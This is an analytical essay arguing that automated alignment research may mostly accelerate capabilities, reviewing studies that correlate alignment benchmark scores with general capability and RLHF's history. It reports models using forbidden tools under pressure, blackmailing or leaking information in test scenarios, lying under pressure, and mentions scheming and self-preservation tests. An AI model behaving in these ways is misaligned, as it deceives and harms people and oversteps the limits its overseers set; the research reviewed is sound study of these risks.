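# What automated alignment research speeds up if checkable alignment results follow capability

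## The plan to hand alignment research to AI systems, and the argument against it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check what the systems do. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more. Training a language model to admit when it does not know an answer is alignment research, while training it to solve harder programming problems is capabilities research. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both closer to what its users intend and more useful to them. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes the difference roughly as getting what you want versus getting what you can measure.

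AI systems now do part of the work in both alignment and capabilities research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and intends it to work on both alignment and deep learning in general. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude models write almost all the research code, run standard experiments mostly by themselves and do most of the reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep these tools.

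The main argument for going further is that if AI systems speed up capabilities research while alignment research is still left to a small number of people, those people will have less and less time to prepare for each new generation of models. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

### How the handover would work

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines the plan in three steps in order to criticise it. First, developers build AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through long tasks on their own, and give them empirical alignment work: writing code, running experiments, designing tests, and attacking a model to find its weak points. The developers also confirm that the agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing some other objective). Second, the agents help assemble the evidence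 that the next generation of agents is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research. Third, once agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research to them.

Under the plan, Agent N works with human researchers to study how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Proponents hope each step up in capability is small enough for the older agent to handle.

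In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people choose the targets, judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment that produced it, and put together the safety assessment. In the later stage, agents invent new research directions and measures of success and increasingly write the assessments, while the human researchers become more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

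Leike gave an early version of this picture when he still worked at OpenAI. In a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he expected AI systems to replace types of task one after another rather than whole employees, and he thought large gains would come only once 99 or 99.9% of the tasks were automated, because the work left to people limits the speedup. If agents do a share *p* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, total output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 for a share of 90%, 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%.

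The plan gives today's researchers a nearer goal than aligning a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. Leike proposes that they build a model that is as good as people are at alignment research and that people have good reason to trust with it. He argues that if human researchers could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

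### Checkable rewards

The argument against the plan depends on what AI systems learn to do well. It uses the idea of a checkable reward, which is a score that a program or a fixed test can assign without anyone judging each result.

The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subjects in which a program can supply the score. Algebra software or a proof checker can verify mathematics, a set of automatic tests can verify code, a database can verify a factual answer, and a game has a winner. Training of this kind maximises

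E[verify(*y*, *y\**)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y\** is the correct one, and "verify" is the program that compares them. E is the average over many questions and answers. The second term measures how far the model in training (π) has moved from a reference model (π_ref), and β sets how heavily the formula penalizes that movement. The formula uses no human judgment of individual answers.

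Many tasks have no program that can score them, so developers usually train a separate model on human preferences to do the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a learned scorer is an approximation, and that the model in training can find its flaws. A program that runs tests takes very little compute, returns the same score every time, and can't be swayed by flattery, but incorrect code can still pass a weak set of tests.

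Checkable rewards shape an AI researcher both during its training and during the research project itself. An agent trained heavily on problems with checkable answers will tend to be strongest on such problems, whatever its developer later asks of it. In the research project, the developer gives the trained agent a score to raise and lets it try one idea after another. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent of this type that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for instance, nine copies of Claude sent their ideas to a server that returned a single number.

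Training determines which skills the agent has, and the project's score determines which of its ideas are kept. The two are separate, so a developer might ask an agent trained largely on programming for a judgement that no program can grade.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Research in either field includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks, terms that Bowkis and colleagues take from Leike. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. The two are ends of a spectrum.

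Capabilities research and alignment research both include crisp and fuzzy tasks. In capabilities research, raising a model's score on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) is crisp, while deciding whether an idea for a new training method deserves a month of work is fuzzy. In alignment research, writing the code for an experiment on deception is crisp, while deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a much stronger one is fuzzy.

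Fuzzy tasks can be easy. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because a person's approval cannot then serve as a training signal, and research may contain errors that nobody notices.

### The verifiability gap, and the reply

The older objection to automating alignment research is that its results are harder to check than those of capabilities research, a difference that can be called the verifiability gap. A capabilities team trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions when it has the chance, but it cannot safely find out by giving the model that chance. It has to use stand-ins, such as behavioural tests, signals from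 inside the network and experiments on weaker models, and then make a fuzzy judgement about how much they reveal. Anthropic, which runs experiments with automated researchers, agrees that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capabilities research.

Griffin attributes the difference to the safety of the feedback. Feedback tends to be either direct or safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but risks killing them, while a test in a petri dish harms nobody but may mislead. For an AI system meant to make money, there are steps in between. A developer can train it to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and a reckless developer could then train it to increase the valuation of a whole company. Each step is more direct and riskier than the last, but even at the last step the company could survive several failures and learn from them.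 Alignment may have no such intermediate steps, since nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

Capabilities research has fuzzy tasks too, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI systems good at them. Some of that progress might well carry over to alignment. But as Griffin notes, the answer to a fuzzy question in capabilities research, such as whether an idea is any good, eventually shows up in benchmark results. It is much less clear where the answer to the corresponding question in alignment would show up, other than in a disaster.

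The reply is that a lot of alignment research is already checkable, and Leike goes through it area by area. One measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), covers several lines of work on supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors. It is the share that a method closes of the accuracy gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Models already in use can be audited automatically. One AI system puts the model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another grades what it does. No person grades the individual transcripts, but the grader is a learned model and so less reliable than a program that runs tests. Automated attacks can measure progress on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. In other areas, Leike suggests, researchers could write a marking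 scheme and refine it until it was hard to cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, add that public benchmarks already exist for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and they set agents to improve the scores.

On this view, even an imperfect score is useful. Leike calls automated auditing the best alignment metric available, though a very imperfect one. He credits it with guiding Anthropic's work during 2025, when each new Claude model he discusses was better aligned than the last. His team spent much of that year on the hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He expects to work around them by letting models try many things, filtering the findings and having the models replicate the interesting ones. He adds that decisions requiring research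 taste currently take up only a small part of the team's time.

### The argument from capability

A different argument against the plan begins by accepting this reply. Suppose that much of alignment research does have checkable scores. It then matters what makes those scores go up, and one candidate is general capability, the common factor behind a model's results on many benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, counts it as good news that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Someone planning to hand alignment research to AI systems could read the same pattern less happily:

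1. AI researchers speed up most the work that a program or fixed test can score.
2. The alignment results that such a test can score mostly follow general capability.
3. Research that raises such a score mostly does so by raising capability.
4. The speed-up does not carry over to unscored work, the alignment research for which no checkable reward exists.

If all four hold, AI researchers assigned to alignment will mostly speed up capabilities.

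Premise 1 relies on the checkable reward both as the signal that trained the agent and as the target it optimizes. Premise 2 is about how models compare with one another. For example, a test of truthfulness might consist of factual questions with tempting wrong answers. A model that knows more will do better on it, whether or not it is more inclined to be honest, so ranking a few dozen models by this test might produce much the same order as ranking them by general capability. A score that orders models in much the same way as general capability is a capability-tracking score.

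Premise 3 is about how research changes a single model, and it does not follow from premise 2. One team might raise the truthfulness score by teaching the model more facts. Another might raise it by training the model to say "I don't know" at the right moments, which leaves its knowledge unchanged. The ranking of existing models is the same in either case. Under premise 3, most successful research is like the first team's and increases capability as a side effect, called a capability externality.

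Premise 4 is meant to rule out one defence of the plan. A defender could accept the argument's claims about scores and still hope that agents with long practice on scored problems would also be good at the rest of alignment research, including judging what a result implies for stronger models.

The four premises could all hold even if the agents were not scheming, every experiment were sound, and every reported score were correct.

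The conclusion combines two claims that need different support. The absolute claim, that alignment labour adds capability, rests on premises 2 and 3. If few alignment scores tracked capability, or if researchers could usually raise the scores by other means, the labour would add little capability. The claim doesn't depend on AI systems doing the research. A human team raising the same scores would have the same effect more slowly, so premise 1 only increases the amount.

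The relative claim is that alignment falls behind capabilities. Premises 1 and 4 alone can support this, provided that unscored work makes up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research and that nobody can skip it. Suppose, for illustration, that agents could take over 95% of capabilities research and 60% of alignment research. By the arithmetic above, capabilities research could then go up to 20 times faster and alignment research up to 2.5 times faster. Alignment research would move faster than it ever had but still fall behind, even if no alignment project added to capability.

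The absolute claim could also be true while the relative one is false. If every gain in capability brought a sufficient gain in alignment, alignment labour would add capability and alignment would still keep up. Research progress in the two fields has no common unit, so alignment keeps up, as Griffin puts it in another footnote, if researchers solve it for a given level of capability by the time systems at that level exist. An experiment in which AI researchers raised an alignment score and left capability unchanged would therefore be evidence against the absolute claim, but almost no evidence against the relative one.

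## How closely alignment scores follow general capability

Premise 2 comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' rankings by general capability with their rankings on a wide range of safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their "safety" covers more than alignment, including whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon.

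### From a table of scores to a correlation

To measure capability, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They arranged the scores in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

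The next step turns the 12 numbers for each model into one. A plain average would give every benchmark the same weight. Ren and colleagues instead used principal component analysis, which looks for the weights that make the weighted sum of scores differ as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit.) These weights are the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's capability score is its weighted sum:

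capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

In the paper, Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the matrix, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. General capability can therefore be treated as a single quantity.

Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capability score. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models, and no models tie, the correlation is

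ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate, and mostly got similar figures.

They treat correlations below 40% as low. By comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The 67.5% figure is slightly low for judging alignment scores, because a benchmark will usually correlate more strongly with the common component than with another single benchmark. If the component explains 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about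 √0.708, or 84%. An alignment score would need a correlation close to 84% to look like another capability benchmark.

### Which scores rose and which fell

Several scores did come close, while others went the opposite way.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
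| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation, as graded by a model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
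| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, but that proportion depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. The study includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Few people would now cite a model's GPQA score as evidence that it is aligned, and later alignment studies use GPQA and Chatbot Arena as measures of capability.

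The figure for WMDP is large and negative almost by definition, since the score falls as a model learns more. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that newer models have declining safety scores for cyber offence and persuasion. The reason is probably similar, since those tests largely measure how good a model is at attacking or persuading. Such scores are of little use for judging whether a model does what its users intend.

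The models are also old. They include Llama-2, Llama-3 and early versions of Qwen and Gemma, all open models from 2024 or before, and developers have since changed how they train models. Ren and colleagues expected the correlations to change. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the paper, they say that TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and predict that sycophancy scores might also start to improve with scale.

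### Knowledge and propensity

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behaviour, but ETHICS scores correlate with capability at 82.2% and MACHIAVELLI scores at −49.9%. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because a more capable model knows more about ethics but does not necessarily behave better. ETHICS tests knowledge, meaning whether a model can recognise the morally relevant facts of a situation, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do.

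They then warn readers not to use the distinction as a shortcut, writing that intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without measurement. Their own data give some reason for the warning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, have a correlation with capability of −37.3% when the passage leaves the answer open and 76.8% when the passage settles it. Tests of robustness to attack are similarly split. A test built from questions that fooled earlier models correlates at 81.5%, while resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlates at between −28% and −43%. Someone could have argued from first principles that all of these tests measure something other than capability.

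Two later benchmarks are designed to separate knowledge from propensity. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It scores accuracy (whether the belief is true) and honesty (whether the model sticks to that belief) separately. TruthfulQA can't separate them, because a false answer may be a mistake or a lie. On MASK, highly capable models tended to get over 70% of the factual questions right, but no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, honesty correlated at −59.9% with training compute.

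*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a task and two tools that could each complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns a server error. If the model doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. That tool takes no inputs, so using it requires hardly any skill.

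The 12 models in the study used the forbidden tool in between 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) and 79.0% (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) of scenarios. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use it, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so all of them would have scored nearly full marks on a test of knowledge. Some of the good behaviour was also superficial. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%.

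Sehwag and colleagues compared these rates with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings and found a correlation of about 0.10. The sign is uncertain because the paper's text relates the rating to safe behaviour, while the graph's caption relates it to harmful behaviour. The size is also uncertain because the sample has only 12 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6. The study shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it can't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

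### Newer models acting as agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks of agent safety on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA.

On R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, the correlation with general capability depends heavily on the scoring formula. The model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.62 with GPQA. Specificity, the share of safe records the model labels safe, had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.07, calculated from the same models' answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the definitions,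 since only F1 gives credit for spotting danger.

Neither F1 nor specificity is a good measure of safety by itself. Labelling every record unsafe would give an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, this comes to 0.690, higher than the F1 of five real models. Specificity would be perfect if every record were labelled safe. Similarly, as Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability doesn't show whether a benchmark is good, since random numbers would have a low correlation too.

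The audit also tested models' behaviour with 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of them and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. On the original panel of 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Its correlation with success at an ordinary customer-service task was 0.60 on the same panel.

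Wang and colleagues then added 19 models. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was 0.07 among the new models and −0.16 across all 40. The link may not have weakened, however. The larger panel includes the original 21 models, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two panels' correlations includes zero, running from −0.25 to 0.78. The same researchers had already been misled once by a small panel. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for their first nine models and fell to 0.16 when they had 20. Still, neither panel supports the idea that greater capability brings less blackmail.

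The relationship between jailbreak resistance and capability is less clear. The correlation was 0.08 on the original panel and 0.34 on the expanded one, where the interval just excludes zero. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for the older models they tested. The two studies used different jailbreak prompts, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the difference fits Ren and colleagues' expectation that correlations would shift as training methods changed.

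### A general factor in alignment

The strongest recent evidence for premise 2 comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of them multi-turn conversations, covering 37 behaviours such as sycophancy, manipulation, privacy and acceptance of correction. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan tries to make the model withdraw its criticism by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and its grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios.

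Petrova and Burden then applied principal component analysis to the alignment scores, as Ren and colleagues had done with capability scores. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on the rest. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (its correlation with the component), but the loading was only −0.113, so self-preservation looks more independent of the component than opposed to it.

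This general factor follows capability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, was 0.72 across the 19 models that have both scores. Capability therefore accounts statistically for about 52% of the variation (0.72 squared). The remaining 48% is the safety-specific part of an alignment score, which general capability does not explain. This part also includes measurement error and any relevant skills that the index misses, so it is an upper limit on what alignment training contributes.

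Sycophancy is among the 36 behaviours with a positive loading. In the older models that Ren and colleagues tested, it got worse as capability increased. Petrova and Burden do not report its correlation with capability separately, but their result is consistent with the prediction that sycophancy would start to improve with scale.

The correlation of 0.72 is much higher than the 0.10 in *PropensityBench*. The choice of capability measure is unlikely to explain the difference, because *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, found a correlation of 0.934 between the Epoch index and Chatbot Arena ratings across 53 models. Chance may explain part of it, since the 95% interval for 0.72 in a sample of 19 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9 and overlaps with the interval for *PropensityBench*. The tests also reward different things. In *PropensityBench* a model only has to avoid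 using a tool, whereas Petrova and Burden's grader reserves the top mark for responses that are both appropriate and helpful. An appropriate but clumsy response loses marks, and handling a difficult conversation well depends partly on capability.

### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is well supported for scores that depend on finding a right answer or giving a generally impressive one, such as TruthfulQA, tests of moral knowledge, ratings of overall answer quality, and detection of unsafe behaviour in records. It has little support for scores that measure whether a model does something it knows to be wrong. Their correlations with capability range from clearly negative for honesty under pressure to near zero for the forbidden tool, with blackmail in between. Broad ratings of conduct, like Petrova and Burden's, seem to mix the two kinds of score.

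Premise 2 is about scores that a program or fixed test can assign, and these can measure either knowledge or propensity. In *PropensityBench*, a program can tell without judgement whether a model has called the forbidden tool, yet the score shows little sign of following capability. Petrova and Burden's scores require a learned grader and follow capability much more closely. An alignment score can therefore be easy to check without tracking capability. How far premise 2 applies to an automated research programme will depend on which scores the developer chooses, and a developer that wants a target separate from capability has some options.

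*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measures how well a model works out which task the user wants. All 14 models in the study could do one shopping task almost perfectly once they knew what to do, but their alignment scores on it varied almost threefold. Ability at the task can't explain that spread, though the models may well have differed in general capability.

### What a comparison between models cannot show

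Even if premise 2 holds, it doesn't explain why a score rises with capability. Models also differ in who made them and how much safety training they received. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to apply, and that this alone could produce the correlation. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause, and said the method makes most sense for models built with the same techniques, or even from the same family.

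Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not yet gone through the training that turns them into chat assistants. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, and MT-Bench scores 64.2%. Differences in later safety training can hardly explain those figures. This check covers only a few of the 2024 benchmarks, and the newer studies of behaviour lack one because they test finished products.

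In those studies, the developer matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations within each of the six developers that had at least four models. The correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores often had quite different safety scores if they came from different developers. Petrova and Burden's results are also mixed. Four Qwen3 models from Alibaba score 3.31, 3.32, 3.45 and 3.77 in order of size, as one would expect if capability raised the scores, but Mistral's small, medium and large models score 3.05, 3.16 and 2.92.

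A developer can also affect a score without changing the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores for refusing harmful requests, but a filter had blocked the requests before they reached either model. Both models are highly capable, so a correlation between capability and alignment scores that included them would partly reflect the filters.

Pooling different kinds of data can create a similar illusion. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and compared their MMLU accuracy with a score for cultural sensitivity. Over the 100 combinations, the correlation was 0.84, but it fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language. A similar correlation with the success rate of attacks went from −0.47 to −0.03. Almost all of the pattern therefore came from differences between whole models and whole languages,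 which have many possible causes. Capability could still be one of them, because subtracting each model's average also removes real differences in capability between models.

The argument against automation depends on why alignment scores correlate with capability. If capability itself raises a score, developers will get the improvement without doing any alignment research. But if safety training raises it, the improvement required that research, and the correlation appears only because the companies with the most capable models also did the most alignment research.

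## When research on an alignment score also raises capability

Premise 3 could be false even if greater capability does raise an alignment score, because a team may have another way to raise it. The idea of a capability externality, the side effect that would be normal if premise 3 were true, comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022).

Hendrycks and Mazeika see capability as having a mixed effect on overall safety, because a more capable model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. They want safety researchers to aim for differential progress, which means improving safety relative to capability, and by more than ordinary development would have. They speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but in practice they ask researchers to report how much each new method changes both the safety metric and a standard measure of capability, such as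 image classification accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice an input unlike anything in the training data. More accurate ordinary image classifiers are also better at it, but some methods improved anomaly detection with hardly any change in accuracy. For this score, something like premise 2 was true and premise 3 was false. They picked the example to show that such progress is possible, so it is little evidence of how common such progress is. Truthfulness is harder to separate from capability because it includes accuracy. They advise safety researchers to work instead on its other two parts, honesty and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its chance of being right).

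### The cheaper way to raise a score

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows what premise 3 needs besides a correlation. Let *M* be a model's alignment score, *C* its general capability and *S* the safety-specific part of the score:

*M* = *rC* + √(1 − *r*²) *S*

All three are measured in standard deviations across a group of models, and *C* and *S* are uncorrelated, so *r* is the correlation between the alignment score and capability. Suppose also, in the argument's favour, that the correlation is entirely causal, so raising one model's *C* by one unit raises its *M* by *r*.

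With *r* at 0.8, the formula becomes *M* = 0.8*C* + 0.6*S*, so a team can raise *M* by 0.6 by adding either 0.75 units of *C* or 1 unit of *S*. A team that cares only about the score will choose whichever takes less effort. That will be capability only if a unit of *S* takes more than 0.75 times as much effort as a unit of *C*. In general, this threshold is √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, which is about 2.3 for a correlation of 0.4 and 0.33 for a correlation of 0.95. A higher correlation therefore makes raising capability more attractive, but the choice still depends on the relative effort. If *r* is negative, as it was for honesty under pressure, extra capability lowers the score.

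One unit of *C* is one standard deviation, or about 2.9 points on the scale Ren and colleagues use (the square root of 70.8% of 12). Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct are 2.96 points apart on that scale, so a unit is roughly the progress from one generation of small models to the next. Meta made that progress by training a new model from scratch, and few alignment projects have the budget for three-quarters of that gain.

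A developer can also set a rule that limits how much a team can raise the score through capability. Suppose the team must start from a given model and has only enough training compute to raise *C* by at most 0.05. Capability can then add no more than 0.04 to the score, so to gain 0.6 the team must raise *S* by at least 0.93, however hard that is compared with raising *C*. Such a rule is easy to impose on an automated alignment researcher, because the developer controls which model it can train and for how long.

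The rule has two weaknesses. *S* includes familiarity with the test, so a gain in *S* may only show that the team trained the model on something close to the test questions. The limit also applies only within the experiment. A method that barely changes the capability of a small model on a small budget could change capability much more in a developer's next full training run.

### The Brier score

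The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match actual outcomes, is a hard case for this reasoning. Across the chat models in Ren and colleagues' study, it correlated 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, and by that figure it is hardly distinguishable from a test of knowledge.

Suppose a model gives an answer together with a confidence *q*, and that answers given with confidence *q* are right with probability *p*. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

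Brier score = E[(*p* − *q*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model is nearly always right.

A model that is right 80% of the time but always reports 95% confidence has a score of 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.1825. A team could train it to report 80% confidence, which removes the first term and lowers the score to 0.16 without making the model more accurate. The team could get the same improvement by raising its accuracy to 82.5% and leaving its reported confidence at 95%.

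Accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points between models. Refinement is 0.24 for a well-calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. That difference of 0.15 is almost seven times the gain from fixing the overconfident model, so ranking many models by Brier score will mostly rank them by accuracy. When researchers compare techniques on one model and its accuracy hardly changes, refinement hardly changes either, so nearly all of the change in the score comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in such comparisons.

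Calibration also takes little work to change. One common technique, temperature tuning, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This changes how confident the model is but not which answer it ranks first. In the illustration's terms, *r* is very high, but *S* takes almost no work to change.

Ren and colleagues still doubt that researchers will keep to single-model comparisons. They point out that early work on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. Once a score becomes popular, there is strong pressure to improve it by whatever means work. Ren and colleagues would prefer metrics designed to exclude capability, such as the square root of the calibration part, which had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. In automated research, software can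 enforce the single-model rule, while a scientific field can rely only on custom, but the developer that writes the rule is under the same pressure to improve the score.

### Human feedback, from alignment research to products

The usual example of alignment research that sped up AI in general is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into popular assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave both an alignment reason and a capability reason for developing it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward formula, and nobody knows how to write one for a task like cleaning a table. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it, which is an alignment problem. The need for a formula also limited what reinforcement learning could do,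 and the researchers hoped to remove that limit too.

In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

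The system then trains to maximise the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward for its outputs. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred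 InstructGPT 85% of the time.

Scores based on raters' preferences track capability, as the figures for Chatbot Arena showed, and building a bigger model is one way to raise them. Training on human feedback is another, and it took far less computing. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

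The training at first lowered GPT-3's scores on ordinary benchmarks for reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French, a drop the paper calls an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original type of training reduced the drop on all these tests. The new model then overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion but stayed behind on the others. This looks like differential progress by the two measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for, because the score the researchers were aiming at rose a lot while capability stayed about the same or fell slightly.

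That result counts against premise 3 if capability means benchmark scores. But RLHF also made language models much more useful, which is what people who cite it as a warning have in mind. Alignment work can add to capability by bringing out abilities that a model already has, by making products that sell, or by giving developers a better training signal. Benchmarks and fixed-model experiments detect some of these better than others.

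### Bringing out what a model can already do

In a January 2022 post about InstructGPT, OpenAI said the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. This training used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training, so it could teach the model little that was new.

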